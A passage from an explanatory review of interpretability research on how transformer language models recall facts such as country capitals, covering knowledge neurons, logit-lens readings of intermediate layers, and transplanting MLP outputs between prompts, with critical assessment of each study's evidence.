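The sums mainly promoted words. A word that rose to first place had usually received a strong push from a few values, and the word it replaced had mostly been overtaken rather than pushed down. The values also causally affect the text. When the researchers held the coefficients of ten values that favour harmless words at a high level, the share of toxic continuations on a set of difficult prompts fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though GPT-2 became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

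Nikankin and colleagues found that models do arithmetic through a collection of heuristics. To recall capitals the same way, a model would need values that promote groups of words.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made a much stronger claim, that a handful of neurons express each fact. They studied BERT, a 12-layer model from 2018 that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, they scored every MLP neuron at the blank by raising its activity from zero to its actual value and adding up the sensitivity of the right answer's probability P along the way:

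$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha .$$

Here w is the neuron's activity and w̄ is its actual value. If only that neuron changes, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in the answer's probability when the neuron is turned off.

For each fact, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the highest score in most of about nine rewordings of the prompt. It adjusted the required share of rewordings for each relation until the average fact had between two and five neurons, so the resulting average of 4.13 depends a good deal on the procedure. Across 34 relations and 27,738 facts, setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. The 29% drop is less impressive than it looks, because the score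 had selected neurons for roughly that effect. A more independent test used text from the web. The neurons for Dublin responded strongly to sentences that called the city the capital of Ireland, and hardly at all to one about enjoying a "Dublin experience" in Ireland's famed city.

Neuron 2 in the toy layer, which has a key for the pair, would behave that way. But two facts from the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts from different relations, so some of each fact's neurons belong to the relation. Dai and colleagues also zeroed the values of the 20 neurons that recurred most often among facts about birthplaces. BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, more than doubled for birthplaces and rose by 1% for other relations. When they did the same for places of work, perplexity rose by 141% for that relation and 10% for others. So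 even the best-known evidence for stored facts includes neurons that many subjects share.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. They found one singular neuron and one plural neuron behind BERT's choice between "this horse" and "these horses". The method selected the plural neuron for every noun they paired with "these" or "those". By Dai and colleagues' measures, grammar was about as localised as facts, and in the same upper layers. Suppressing the plural neuron also made "several" and "both" less likely, as well as "scattered", which often precedes plural nouns although grammar doesn't require a plural after it. Niu and colleagues concluded that such neurons store "token expression patterns", or habits of word use, which do not amount to knowledge.

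They also objected that the effects are weak. Suppressing the number neurons reversed BERT's choice in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cited tests by Yao and colleagues in which changing the knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. A 29% fall can lower the right answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.43 and still leave it as the model's top answer. These weak effects are a serious problem for the idea that four neurons hold a fact, but less of a problem for the idea of a shared operation. A neuron that favours plural words before any plural noun is a crude mechanism, but many arguments share it.

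*Knowledge Localization* (2024) reports that different wordings of the same question lead to different neurons for many facts, across models, relations and methods of finding the neurons. This is another problem for the key-value account, because a stored entry for Poland's capital should be the same whether the prompt is "The capital of Poland is" or "Poland's capital is". Dai and colleagues' filter would tend to hide the problem, because it discards neurons that appear for only a few wordings.

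Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, repeated the attribution on the last MLP of GPT-2 Small. Eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of 20 facts, which would not happen if each neuron stored one fact. Zeroing the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, the opposite of the result in BERT. Balogh argues that these neurons push the prediction towards function words such as "the" and "in", and that the facts reach the last layer through attention. The experiment covered only one layer of one small model, and Balogh accepts that MLPs in the middle layers may promote correct answers.

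### Neurons for a relation, neurons for a subject

If a model has neurons like neuron 3, disabling them should affect facts about subjects that weren't used to find them. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model family. They used 12 relations, such as a company's CEO or a star's constellation, with more than 300 facts for each. The relations did not include country capitals.

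The researchers tested every neuron as a possible detector of each relation. They averaged the neuron's output over all the tokens of a prompt and measured how well the average separated prompts about that relation, such as CEOs, from prompts about the others. For each relation they kept the best 3,000 neurons, out of about 836,000 in the smaller model. Their count covers the outputs of all three matrices in a Llama MLP, so it doesn't correspond one to one with keys and values. Most of the 3,000 were in the middle layers.

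They then set these outputs to zero and tested the model on 50 facts per relation whose subjects had not appeared in the search. Accuracy dropped for most relations, while disabling 3,000 random neurons made little difference. So the model had lost something that facts about different subjects share. The size of the drop varied by relation. Disabling 50 neurons cut accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, but the model still got about 20% of occupations right with 50,000 disabled.

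Disabling neurons made the models fail on some facts within a relation but not others, and the effect was cumulative. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 103 questions correctly with 1,000 neurons disabled but wrongly with 3,000 disabled. When the researchers disabled only the additional 2,000 neurons, it failed on just 25 of those questions. The facts the models still recalled tended to be more common in a large public text collection, though the difference was statistically significant only for the larger model.

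Some relations share many more neurons than others. "Mother" and "father" have 2,053 of their 3,000 in common, but they also have many subjects in common. Most pairs overlap far less. A person's occupation and their position in a sport, for example, share 297. The effects of disabling neurons don't closely match these overlaps. Disabling the neurons for which sport someone plays damaged recall of their position, but disabling the position neurons didn't damage recall of the sport. Disabling the constellation neurons affected recall of which continent a landmark is on. Recall of some relations improved, including company headquarters, which improved slightly when the CEO neurons were disabled. Average accuracy on other relations stayed roughly stable until 3,000 to 10,000 neurons were disabled.

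The method may have found neurons that recognise the wording of the question. It averages over the whole prompt, including the words that name the relation, so it would certainly pick up such neurons. The neurons it found can't respond only to English words, since disabling them also lowered accuracy in nearly all of the five other languages tested, including German and Chinese. But a neuron that detects the meaning "CEO of" in any language could be passing the relation on to a lookup table. The survival of common facts is as ambiguous as Pavlick's result on frequent countries, since either strong stored entries or well-learned subject vectors would explain it.

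Subjects also appear to have their own neurons. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to the name of each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities, whatever the prompt asked. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. Multiplying the activity of Obama's neuron by −3 reduced a score for recall of facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12 and left the score for Trump at 0.996. The neurons of 131 entities passed a similar test. Most misspellings of Obama's name also activated his neuron.

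The reverse experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers replaced the name with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X the average vector of many entities, and activated one entity's neuron there. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer appeared among its top five words 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. They chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity, which inflates the result, and the effects were weaker in the six other models.

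A neuron that gives access to several facts about Obama is not an entry for any one of them. It fits the first step of enrich-then-select. But it might also just identify Obama, with later layers computing who his spouse is, which is how a function would receive its argument.

### Combinations of neurons

Recalling capitals may depend on many neurons that mean little individually, in which case no method will find a single neuron responsible. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied a seemingly manageable case. They extracted five MLP layers from a language model that turn an athlete's name into a representation of the athlete's sport. The extracted layers were right about 86% of the time on a filtered set of names. The researchers ruled out some simple explanations but thought they had mostly failed to work out how the layers do this.

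Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as mapping the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting them. Such a set is closer to a function than a single knowledge neuron is, although it could still consist of separate entries for separate cities.

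Many researchers have given up on neurons as units and use *sparse autoencoders* instead. These are separate networks, trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few learned directions called features, which are supposed to be easier to interpret. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested that assumption on models including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. In such models, each neuron's coefficient is the product of two scores,

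$$m_i = (g_i \cdot x)\; \text{swish}(k_i \cdot x),$$

where g is a second set of input weights and swish is a smooth version of σ. The layer still adds up values in proportion to these coefficients, so the key-value reading carries over.

In one test, a language model summarised what activates a neuron or autoencoder feature, then predicted its activity on new text. In the middle layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, neurons scored 0.71 and features 0.78, not far above the 0.68 for an MLP with random weights. One of the researchers also inspected 50 of each without knowing which was which, and saw no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons and 35 of the features. Geva and colleagues' annotators had found a pattern for every key, but a pattern only had to appear in three of 25 texts to count.

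Another test measures whether an edit can change one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's capital, without changing others, such as its continent. Edits changed the intended attribute about 1% of the time with neurons and 0.2% with autoencoder features. The other attributes nearly always stayed intact, but this is expected when edits have almost no effect. If either method had isolated a unit for the capital of Japan, the edits should have succeeded much more often.

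"Memory" may be too narrow a word for what a value contributes. In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) argues that recalling facts is one case of a general operation, in which an active feature brings in others that the weights associate with it. These associations can also be matters of meaning, as when "bachelor" brings in "unmarried", and they can be wrong. Beckmann contrasts recall with combining features, as when an MLP merges "Michael" and "Jordan" into one person before recalling that he plays basketball. Mathematically, both are the same matrix product. Combining describes it as each output collecting contributions from many inputs, while recall describes it as each input adding its own row of stored associations.

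To make the distinction more than a matter of perspective, Beckmann proposes a measurement. For an output feature k, divide the largest weight it receives from any input feature i by the total of all the weights:

$$CR_k = \frac{\max_i |w_{ik}|}{\sum_i |w_{ik}|} .$$

A ratio near 1 would indicate recall, because nearly all the weight would come from one input. Four equal inputs would give a ratio of 0.25, which would indicate combination. Beckmann has not yet tried this measure on a trained model. It also wouldn't distinguish stored capitals from get_capital. The ratio is 1 in both designs of the toy layer, because "Warsaw" receives all its weight from neuron 2 in the first and the offset d receives all its weight from neuron 3 in the second. A researcher would still have to find out whether the dominant input stands for Poland's capital in particular or for capitals in general.

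## What intermediate layers predict: first the country, then the capital

The logit lens reads the whole vector at the last position, so it doesn't require finding the neurons involved in recalling a capital, which may number in the hundreds. Merullo and colleagues found that the top predicted word is often the country in earlier layers and its capital in later ones. The name get_capital(x) comes from this observation.

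### Poland at layer 15, Warsaw at layer 19

In one prompt, Merullo and colleagues give GPT-2 Medium a worked example (Somalia and Mogadishu) and then ask for Poland's capital. The model has 24 layers, numbered from 0, and decoding the outputs of the first twelve gives nonsense. "Poland" ranks first after layers 15 to 18, and "Warsaw" ranks first from layer 19 to the end. The researchers call the first period *argument formation*, the switch from "Poland" to "Warsaw" *function application*, and the remaining layers, where the top word no longer changes, *saturation*.

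Merullo and colleagues took the same readings for 248 countries and territories, for 1,567 verbs and their past tenses, and for colour words that the model had to capitalise. They tested six models: four sizes of GPT-2, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. In most of the models, the average ranks of argument and answer cross in an X roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. The X is clearer in larger models. The researchers suspect that this is partly because more layers give more readings, which makes it less likely that the country appears and disappears within a single layer.

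The averages include only questions that the model answered correctly, so the capital necessarily ranks first at the final layer. Nothing in this selection requires the country to rise earlier, so that rise is the informative part of the X-shaped pattern. The switch from country to capital is also more gradual than the ranks suggest. The top word changes from one layer to the next, but the gap between the two scores shifts over several layers, so there may be no single layer at which the model "calls" get_capital.

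The country can also rank first in intermediate layers without the capital later replacing it. When GPT-2 Medium is asked for Poland's capital without a worked example, it starts a full sentence with "The" instead of naming the city. "Poland" still ranks first after layers 18 to 22, but "The" regains first place in the last layer. Merullo and colleagues interpret this as argument formation in a model that tends to answer in full sentences.

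The BLOOM result needs a separate check. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that in more than half of BLOOM's layers, the top reading is often just the input token at that position. But this error wouldn't produce the X. The capital prompts end in a colon, so a lens that echoed its input would show a colon, not "Poland". It's hard to see how the error could make an argument appear, though it could hide one.

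### Prompts and relations without the pattern

Merullo and colleagues have a good control for the possibility that "Poland" rises only because the prompt mentions it. They add a sentence to the prompt that gives Warsaw as Poland's capital, so the prompt now mentions Poland twice. "Poland" then no longer ranks first at any layer. "Warsaw" ranks first from layer 16, three layers earlier than before, and the X disappears from the averages too. On such prompts, attention heads can presumably copy the answer from the text, and removing MLPs does much less damage. So the country's rise has something to do with having to recall the answer.

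The X also disappears for some facts that the model does have to recall. Merullo and colleagues tested six more relations on GPT-2 Medium:

| Relation | Accuracy | Does the argument rise first? |
|---|---|---|
| Country to language | 71% | No |
| Person to nationality | 73% | No |
| Animal to its kind | 30% | No |
| Adjective to its "un-" form | 12% | Yes |
| Verb to its third-person form | 22% | Yes |
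| Noun to its plural | 52% | Only some of the time |

In the first three relations, several subjects can share an answer. The X is absent there, which fits the idea of a fixed offset, since adding the same offset can't turn both Argentina and Mexico into exactly "Spanish". Noun plurals fit this explanation less well, because the relation is one-to-one and the model is fairly good at it, yet the results are mostly negative. Any rule drawn from so few relations is tentative.

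Country to language is the most telling comparison, because the subjects are countries again. The model gets 71% of the languages right without the country's name ever becoming the top prediction, so it doesn't need a readable argument to answer a question about a country. Merullo and colleagues speculate that if earlier layers have already enriched the country's vector with the attribute, attention heads can extract it directly. Otherwise, they suggest, the heads copy the plain country, and later layers have to apply the function. GPT-2 Medium might therefore recall languages by enrich-then-select and capitals by a shared operation. The absence of the country's name can't confirm this, because the heads might still copy "Argentina" in a form that the unembedding doesn't turn into the country's name.

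### The heads that carry the country

Lv and colleagues wanted to know how the country gets to the last position. They worked mainly with GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, and used prompts without a worked example, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". Fifteen countries in 15 templates gave them 225 prompts. These prompts vary little, because every template ends in "the capital of", the country and "is", and only the opening words change. The countries are also easy, because for most of them, including France, Japan and Egypt, the capital is the obvious city to guess. Australia and Canada are among the few exceptions.

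The country's probability becomes noticeable after layer 9, and the capital's overtakes it after layer 10. To find the heads responsible, Lv and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over all the prompts, which removes information about which country the prompt names, and measured how much the capital's final score fell. Head 8 in layer 9 (L9H8) and head 0 in layer 10 (L10H0) mattered most. Both give most of their attention to the country, and the more weight they give it, the more their output favours the country's name, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.90. The heads thus carry the country, which is the argument of get_capital, to the position where the model predicts the capital.

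L10H0 does this for many tasks. L9H8 is more specialised, and is inactive when the model is asked which company developed a product. L9H8 also performs part of the function. When Lv and colleagues applied its matrices to a country's vector and decoded the result, correct capitals appeared among the top five words. Some appeared even when they used the country's starting vector, before any layer had revised it.

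Enrichment can't explain that last result unless the starting vector for "France" already contains some trace of Paris, because no earlier layer has had a chance to add it. One set of weights that turns several countries into their capitals looks like a small get_capital, located in an attention head rather than an MLP. But those weights could also store each country-capital pair separately, since each head in GPT-2 Small works in 64 dimensions, enough to send 15 independent country vectors to 15 arbitrary outputs. Lv and colleagues don't report how many of the capitals L9H8 gets right.

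In "France's capital is", the word "capital" comes after "France", so it can't affect the vector at "France". The same two heads are still important in these prompts, so they don't depend on information about the relation being present at the country's position. With this word order, the country's probability after layer 9 falls from about 50% to 5%, and "located" becomes the most likely prediction. The difference disappears when the prompt includes an example, which suggests that the prompt alone didn't make clear what kind of answer was expected.

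### Splitting an MLP's output into heads and an intercept

Lv and colleagues then asked what the MLPs do with the country once it arrives. They approximated each MLP's output at the last position as a weighted sum of what had come into the layer, plus a constant vector:

$$m^{\ell} \approx b^{\ell} + \sum_{h} w^{\ell,h} a^{\ell,h} + w^{\ell,r}\, r^{\ell}_{\text{pre}} .$$

Each weight w is a single number. A weight of −1 for a head would mean that the MLP cancels that head's contribution, and a positive weight would mean that the MLP amplifies it. The *intercept* b is a vector, the same for all 225 prompts, that represents what the MLP adds regardless of the country.

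Lv and colleagues conclude that the MLP makes the country stand out. In layer 9, it does so mostly by weakening the other contributions. Only three of the 13 weights are positive, and the largest, 0.08, strengthens L9H8's contribution by 8%, while head 11's weight of −0.64 cuts its contribution by nearly two-thirds. In layer 10, the MLP slightly weakens L10H0, the other head that carries the country, with a weight of about −0.07.

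Lv and colleagues report that the approximation's error is about 1% of the output's length in most layers. This probably understates the error, because they divide the root mean squared error by the length of the whole vector. If the mean is taken over the vector's 768 coordinates, as is usual, the reported error should be multiplied by √768, or about 28. The error for layer 10 then rises from 0.98% to about 27%. The weights are also less stable than Lv and colleagues suggest. When they refitted layer 10 on different subsets of the prompts, the weight for head 8 varied between −0.33 and −1.43.

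The approximations did better in a more practical test, where they replaced the real MLP outputs. The capital's average score was 13.15, compared with 13.08 in the original model. But the prompts all end in nearly the same way, so a large part of each MLP's output may be the same for every prompt. Lv and colleagues don't report a fit with the intercept alone, which would show how much the weights contribute.

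### An update that decodes to neither word

Before the layer-10 MLP acts, the lens assigns a probability of 54% to the country and 28% to the capital. Afterwards, the probabilities are 29% and 32%. So the MLP must move the capital ahead of the country, yet decoding its output alone gives both words a probability of about 0%.

An example with three words shows that there is no contradiction. Each word has its own coordinate, so a vector's coordinates are the words' scores.

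| Vector | Poland | Warsaw | Third word | Resulting probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the MLP | 5 | 4 | −5 | 73%, 27%, 0% |
| MLP output | −1 | 1 | 6 | 0%, 1%, 99% |
| Sum | 4 | 5 | 1 | 27%, 72%, 1% |

A change of one point each is enough to reverse the order of Poland and Warsaw, while the third word started so far behind that 6 extra points don't help it. Yet the MLP's output, viewed by itself, seems to be about the third word. Lv and colleagues therefore advise caution in applying the logit lens to the output of a single MLP or head. The prediction depends on how that output changes the scores of words that were already close.

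The real update raises Warsaw's probability less than the one in the table. The country loses 25 percentage points, but the capital gains only 4, and the other 21 go to other words. "Function application" in GPT-2 Small thus mostly lowers the country's probability. The capital had already reached 20% before layer 10, so the model had largely picked out the right city from more than 50,000 possible tokens before the MLP that supposedly applies get_capital.

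### The cosine of 0.946

Lv and colleagues argue that the intercept applies the function. Their main evidence is that it points from the country to the capital, with a cosine of 0.946. A cosine of 1 means two vectors have the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. However, they calculated this cosine only after projecting the intercept onto the plane that contains the country's and the capital's rows of the unembedding.

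In the three-word example, the full MLP output, (−1, 1, 6), has a cosine of only 0.23 with the direction from Poland to Warsaw. Projection onto the Poland–Warsaw plane removes the third coordinate and leaves (−1, 1), whose cosine is exactly 1. In GPT-2 Small, projection removes 766 of the 768 dimensions. The cosine measures only the direction of what remains, not its size, and Lv and colleagues don't report how much of the intercept remains.

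High cosines are also much easier to get in a plane. A randomly oriented vector, once projected, is equally likely to point in any direction, so the chance of exceeding 0.946 is

$$\frac{\arccos(0.946)}{\pi} \approx \frac{18.9^\circ}{180^\circ} \approx 0.105 ,$$

or about one in ten. For a single country, this would be weak evidence.

The figure of 0.946 would be much stronger evidence if it were an average over countries. The intercept is one vector, but each of the 15 countries has its own plane, and a random vector would be very unlikely to point the right way in nearly all of them. Lv and colleagues don't say how they combined the countries, but their other figures suggest that they averaged, because those can't easily all come from one prompt. The layer-10 MLP's whole output has a cosine of 0.048 with the country's row and 0.034 with the capital's. After projection, its cosine with the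 direction from country to capital is 0.361, which can be positive only if the capital's row is at least 41% longer than the country's. But just before the MLP acts, the two cosines are 0.213 and 0.197 and the country is still ahead, which requires the capital's row to be less than about 8% longer. Averaging over prompts could produce this mismatch, and so could the rescaling before the unembedding, which this calculation ignores.

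Even as an average, 0.946 isn't equivalent to 15 separate confirmations. If the names of countries have something in common in the unembedding, and so do the names of capitals, a vector that points from one group to the other will do well in every plane. The results for other models and tasks are lower:

| Model and task | Layer | Cosine after projection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, capitals | 10 | 0.946 |
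| GPT-2 Small, product developers | 8 | 0.635 |
| GPT-2 Medium, capitals | 15 | 0.661 |
| GPT-2 Large, capitals | 27 | 0.821 |
| Llama-2-7B, capitals | 19 | 0.882 |
| Llama-2-7B, capitals | 22 | 0.772 |

The choice of layer matters too. In GPT-2 Large, the capital first overtakes the country at layer 22, but Lv and colleagues place function application at layer 27, where the country's probability drops and the intercept is best aligned. In GPT-2 Medium, 0.661 is the highest value across the 24 layers. That would be respectable for an average over 15 planes but unimpressive for a single plane, since the best of 24 random vectors would almost always exceed it.

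Even if the intercept points from countries to capitals, it can't be the whole of get_capital, because it is the same vector for France and Japan. It can favour capitals over countries, but something else in the residual stream has to favour "Paris" over "Tokyo". In the word-vector version of a shared operation, that something is the country's own vector, and France + d lands near Paris. Alternatively, head L9H8 may have already added a weak "Paris" signal along with "France", so that the MLP only has to suppress country names. This would be closer to selecting an answer than to computing one. The cosine is compatible with both possibilities. Subtracting the layer-10 intercept and checking whether the capital still overtakes the country would at least show whether the intercept is necessary, but Lv and colleagues report such a subtraction only for the last layer.

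Lv and colleagues also found an exception in OPT-1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 2022. For a prompt about the capital of England, the intercept at layer 20 has a projected cosine of only 0.1 with the direction from "England" to "London", but 0.778 with the direction from "England" to "not". The MLP was pushing the output towards a sentence such as "the capital of England is not…". So they don't claim that intercepts always point to the answer, and they recommend examining each case separately.

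### Saturation, by rank and by probability

Merullo and colleagues tracked the ranks of words, and their third stage doesn't appear when probabilities are measured instead. In GPT-2 Small, Lv and colleagues found that the probabilities of both country and capital fall sharply at the end of the network. The capital's probability is 32% after layer 10 and 13% after the heads of layer 11 have added their outputs. Probability also falls in prompts with one or two worked examples, so the examples in Merullo's prompts don't explain the disagreement. The choice of measure can, because a word can lose more than half its probability and still rank first.

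Most heads in the last layer attend to the first token of the prompt, and some add common words such as "the" and "and", which lowers the capital's probability. When Lv and colleagues restricted these heads to the last position, the capital's probability at that point rose from 13% to 32%. The last MLP also pushes the output towards an average of common words. Subtracting its intercept helped too, and the model's final probability for the capital reached about 26%.

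Lv and colleagues call this an "anti-overconfidence mechanism" and suggest that it arises because training penalises confident mistakes heavily. This is plausible because many words other than a city can follow "the capital of France is". They call their account of the last MLP anecdotal because they could test it only in the GPT-2 family. Balogh's later finding that GPT-2 Small's last MLP favours function words is consistent with their account. In Llama-2-7B, the last MLP also lowers the capital's probability, but the last layer's attention heads raise it.

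### What the logit lens misses

The lens is least reliable in the early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) warns that its top-ranked words there are hard to trust. Most of them fall outside the thousand most frequent tokens, probably just because most of the vocabulary does. So the nonsense words in GPT-2 Medium's first twelve layers aren't evidence that the model hasn't started processing Poland. Those layers could be adding information to the country's vector in a format that the unembedding can't decode.

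The *tuned lens* adds a trained correction at each layer so that its reading matches the model's final prediction. This fixes the format, but according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a lens trained this way tends to skip the intermediate concept and show the final answer. For the prompt about Poland, it might show "Warsaw" in the layers where the logit lens shows "Poland". Failing to find the argument X in tuned-lens readings would therefore be weak evidence against Merullo's stages. The Jacobian lens is better suited to the question because it isn't trained to reproduce the answer.

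These readings don't show whether the model uses the word that the lens displays. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the logit lens "fundamentally correlational". For example, *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) finds the same sequence of argument, intermediate result and answer in two-step questions, but little evidence that the intermediate signal is causal.

The best causal evidence on capitals from a recent model is mixed. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, swapping France for China in Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that the model can use a readable vector as an argument. But the paper also lists one-step factual recall among the tasks that can proceed without these readable representations. A model may therefore be able to find "Paris" without "France" appearing in any lens.

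## Moving an MLP's output into another prompt

If an MLP in GPT-2 Medium applies get_capital to Poland, its output might also turn China into Beijing. To test this, Merullo and colleagues took a prompt about Poland's capital, where the top word changes from "Poland" to "Warsaw" at layer 19, and saved the vector that this layer's MLP adds at the last position. They then ran the model on the nonsense prompt "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which makes "China" a likely next word and contains no hint about capitals. When they replaced the outputs of the MLPs in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, "Beijing" became the top word.

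They repeated the test with other countries, and with vectors from two other tasks:

| Task | Answer's average rank before | Answer ranked first afterwards | No real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 10th | 21.3% | 37% |
| Capitalising a word | 5th | 53.5% | 4% |
| Past tense | 7th | 7.8% | 19% |

The right capital rose from about 10th place to 3rd on average. But this average is based on 1/rank, which gives first places a lot of weight. If 21.3% of the capitals came first, the others must have averaged only about 6th or 7th.

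The vector also worked on US states, raising the rank of their capitals from about 17th to 4th. The past-tense vector did nearly as well on irregular verbs as on regular ones, so it can't just be promoting the ending "-ed".

When the transplant failed, the country usually remained the model's top prediction. Sometimes the model predicted the wrong city instead, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 Medium had never learned the capitals of some less common countries. Tokenization caused other failures. The word "purple" is one token but "Purple" is two, "Pur" and "ple", and the capitalising vector was less effective on such words.

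Replacing a single MLP's output moved the right answer up the ranking, but not to first place, and the gain was about the same at every layer from 18 onwards. The full transplant adds the vector six times, so it is a stronger intervention than the original update at layer 19, although neighbouring MLPs may have contributed updates in the same direction. The experiment compares the transplant only with the unmodified model. Inserting a vector that promotes city names in general would have been a stricter control.

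In GPT-J, the same procedure worked well for capitalising words but only weakly for naming capital cities and forming past tenses. GPT-J may solve those two tasks in a less general way, or the transplant may work best at different layers. So the evidence that an MLP outputs a get_capital vector that can be moved between prompts comes mainly from one small model.

### Where the choice of Beijing comes from

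Like the intercept in Lv and colleagues' analysis, the saved vector is the same for every country. Write x for the vector at the last position before the transplant, o for the saved vector and e for a word's row in the unembedding. Ignoring the rescaling and the attention heads in the last layers, the final score of a word w is

$$\text{score}(w) = e_w \cdot x + 6\, e_w \cdot o .$$

The second term doesn't depend on the country, so the preference for Beijing over Tokyo must come from x. Later MLPs can't produce it, because the transplant has replaced every MLP from layer 18 to the last layer, 23. The remaining attention heads might produce it, since one head in GPT-2 Small seems to map some countries to their capitals.

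Before the transplant, the right capital already ranks about 10th out of 50,257 tokens on average, even though the prompt has nothing to do with capitals. This suggests that x already favours Beijing. Earlier layers may have added information about the capital to the vector for "China", as enrich-then-select predicts.

Word-vector arithmetic would work too, but it also needs the fact to be somewhere other than in o. Suppose that Beijing's row is roughly China's vector plus an offset d, and that Tokyo's is Japan's vector plus the same offset. Then

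$$(e_{\text{Beijing}} - e_{\text{Tokyo}}) \cdot x_{\text{China}} \approx (x_{\text{China}} - x_{\text{Japan}}) \cdot x_{\text{China}} ,$$

which is positive as long as China's vector resembles itself more than it resembles Japan's. The offset has cancelled out. What links Beijing to China is the resemblance between their vectors, and o contributes only the push from countries towards capitals. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) builds a theory on Merullo's result with the same division of labour. In that theory, an answer's vector has one part that belongs to the task and another that is specific to the answer. Adding the task's part to a word can give the right answer only if the word already supplies the specific part.

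Two words can also resemble each other just because they often appear together. For Australia, this would favour Sydney, but o could still put Canberra first if it promotes capitals more than other cities. Merullo and colleagues don't give separate results for countries like Australia, where this cruder method would be easiest to recognise.

The transplant is therefore good evidence against pairwise storage in the late MLPs, but much weaker evidence that they compute capitals.

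### Are the differences parallel?

Word-vector arithmetic works only if the differences between the vectors for countries and their capitals point in nearly the same direction. A similar condition applies to *steering vectors*, which researchers make by averaging the differences between a model's internal vectors on contrasting prompts and use to change the model's behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering vectors fail mainly when the individual differences point in different directions, because they then largely cancel in the average.

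In Llama-2-7b, the differences for capitals seem parallel enough that a capital offset could work if it acts on the right part of the vector. After Feucht and colleagues filtered the vectors for meaning, sums such as Athens − Greece + China were about as accurate as the model itself given five worked examples. Keeping only 256 of the filter's 4,096 dimensions did not reduce accuracy.

Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, make a broader claim about six models with 6 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model five worked examples and took its internal vectors at the country (q), the separator before the answer (s) and the capital (a). They reduced these vectors to 30 principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and fitted

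$$a_i = \alpha q_i + \beta s_i + \gamma$$

for each component i. In the three best cases, the formula explained between 89% and 99% of the variation for capitals, depending on the model. When they shuffled the answers, it explained 1% or 2%.

These fits are less informative than they look. The model predicts the capital at the separator, so s may already contain the answer. The three tokens are also close together in the prompt, so a component that recorded only which example they belong to would fit very well, and shuffling would ruin that fit too. Lee and Vijayan also changed the vector at the last separator in five layers. Changes along the three best-fitting components altered 72% to 100% of the answers about capitals in the four models they tested, compared with 0% to 25% for the worst-fitting ones. So the models use these components, but the altered answers don't show that they do so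 by adding vectors.

### Subtracting the vector and removing the MLPs

If adding an offset d turns "brown" into "Brown", subtracting it should turn "Brown" back into "brown". Merullo and colleagues report that subtracting the capitalising vector does this in GPT-2 Medium, but their accuracy figures support it only indirectly. Their task lists coloured objects and asks for the colour of one of them. A worked example gives its answer as "Silver", so the model has to answer "Brown" even though the word appears as "brown" in the prompt. With the top third of its MLPs removed, GPT-2 Medium got 4.5% right. Adding the capitalising vector in their place raised this to 29.5%, compared with 41% for the intact model, and subtracting the vector lowered it to zero. But when the example answer was "silver" and lower case was correct, adding and subtracting the vector both reduced accuracy, and adding it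 caused the larger drop.

The 72% is impressive because one fixed vector largely replaced about eight MLPs. But whether a word needs a capital letter doesn't depend on which colour it is. The nearest result for capital cities comes from questions without a worked example, where replacing the MLPs in layers 19 to 23 with the Poland vector raised accuracy from 5.6% to 33.0%. Some of that gain probably comes from making the model answer with a city immediately instead of starting a full sentence.

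Merullo and colleagues also removed MLPs without replacing them, starting with the last layer and working down. They compared the two versions of the coloured-objects task, which differ by one letter in the example. Removing 24 of BLOOM's MLPs (39 billion parameters in total) lowered its accuracy by 73 points, to 1%, when it had to capitalise the colour, but by only 17 points when it could copy the colour from the prompt. The five other models showed the same pattern, as did the capitals task, where the easier version gives the answer in the prompt.

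Late MLPs thus seem to matter much more for producing a word that isn't in the prompt than for copying one that is. The capitals result is consistent with a shared operation, but we would see the same result if those MLPs stored a lookup table or only promoted city names.

### Function vectors

A constant vector can do more if it is added early enough for later layers to act on it. It then only has to indicate the relation, as the word "capital" does in a question, and the later layers can get from Poland to Warsaw. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found vectors of this kind in the outputs of attention heads.

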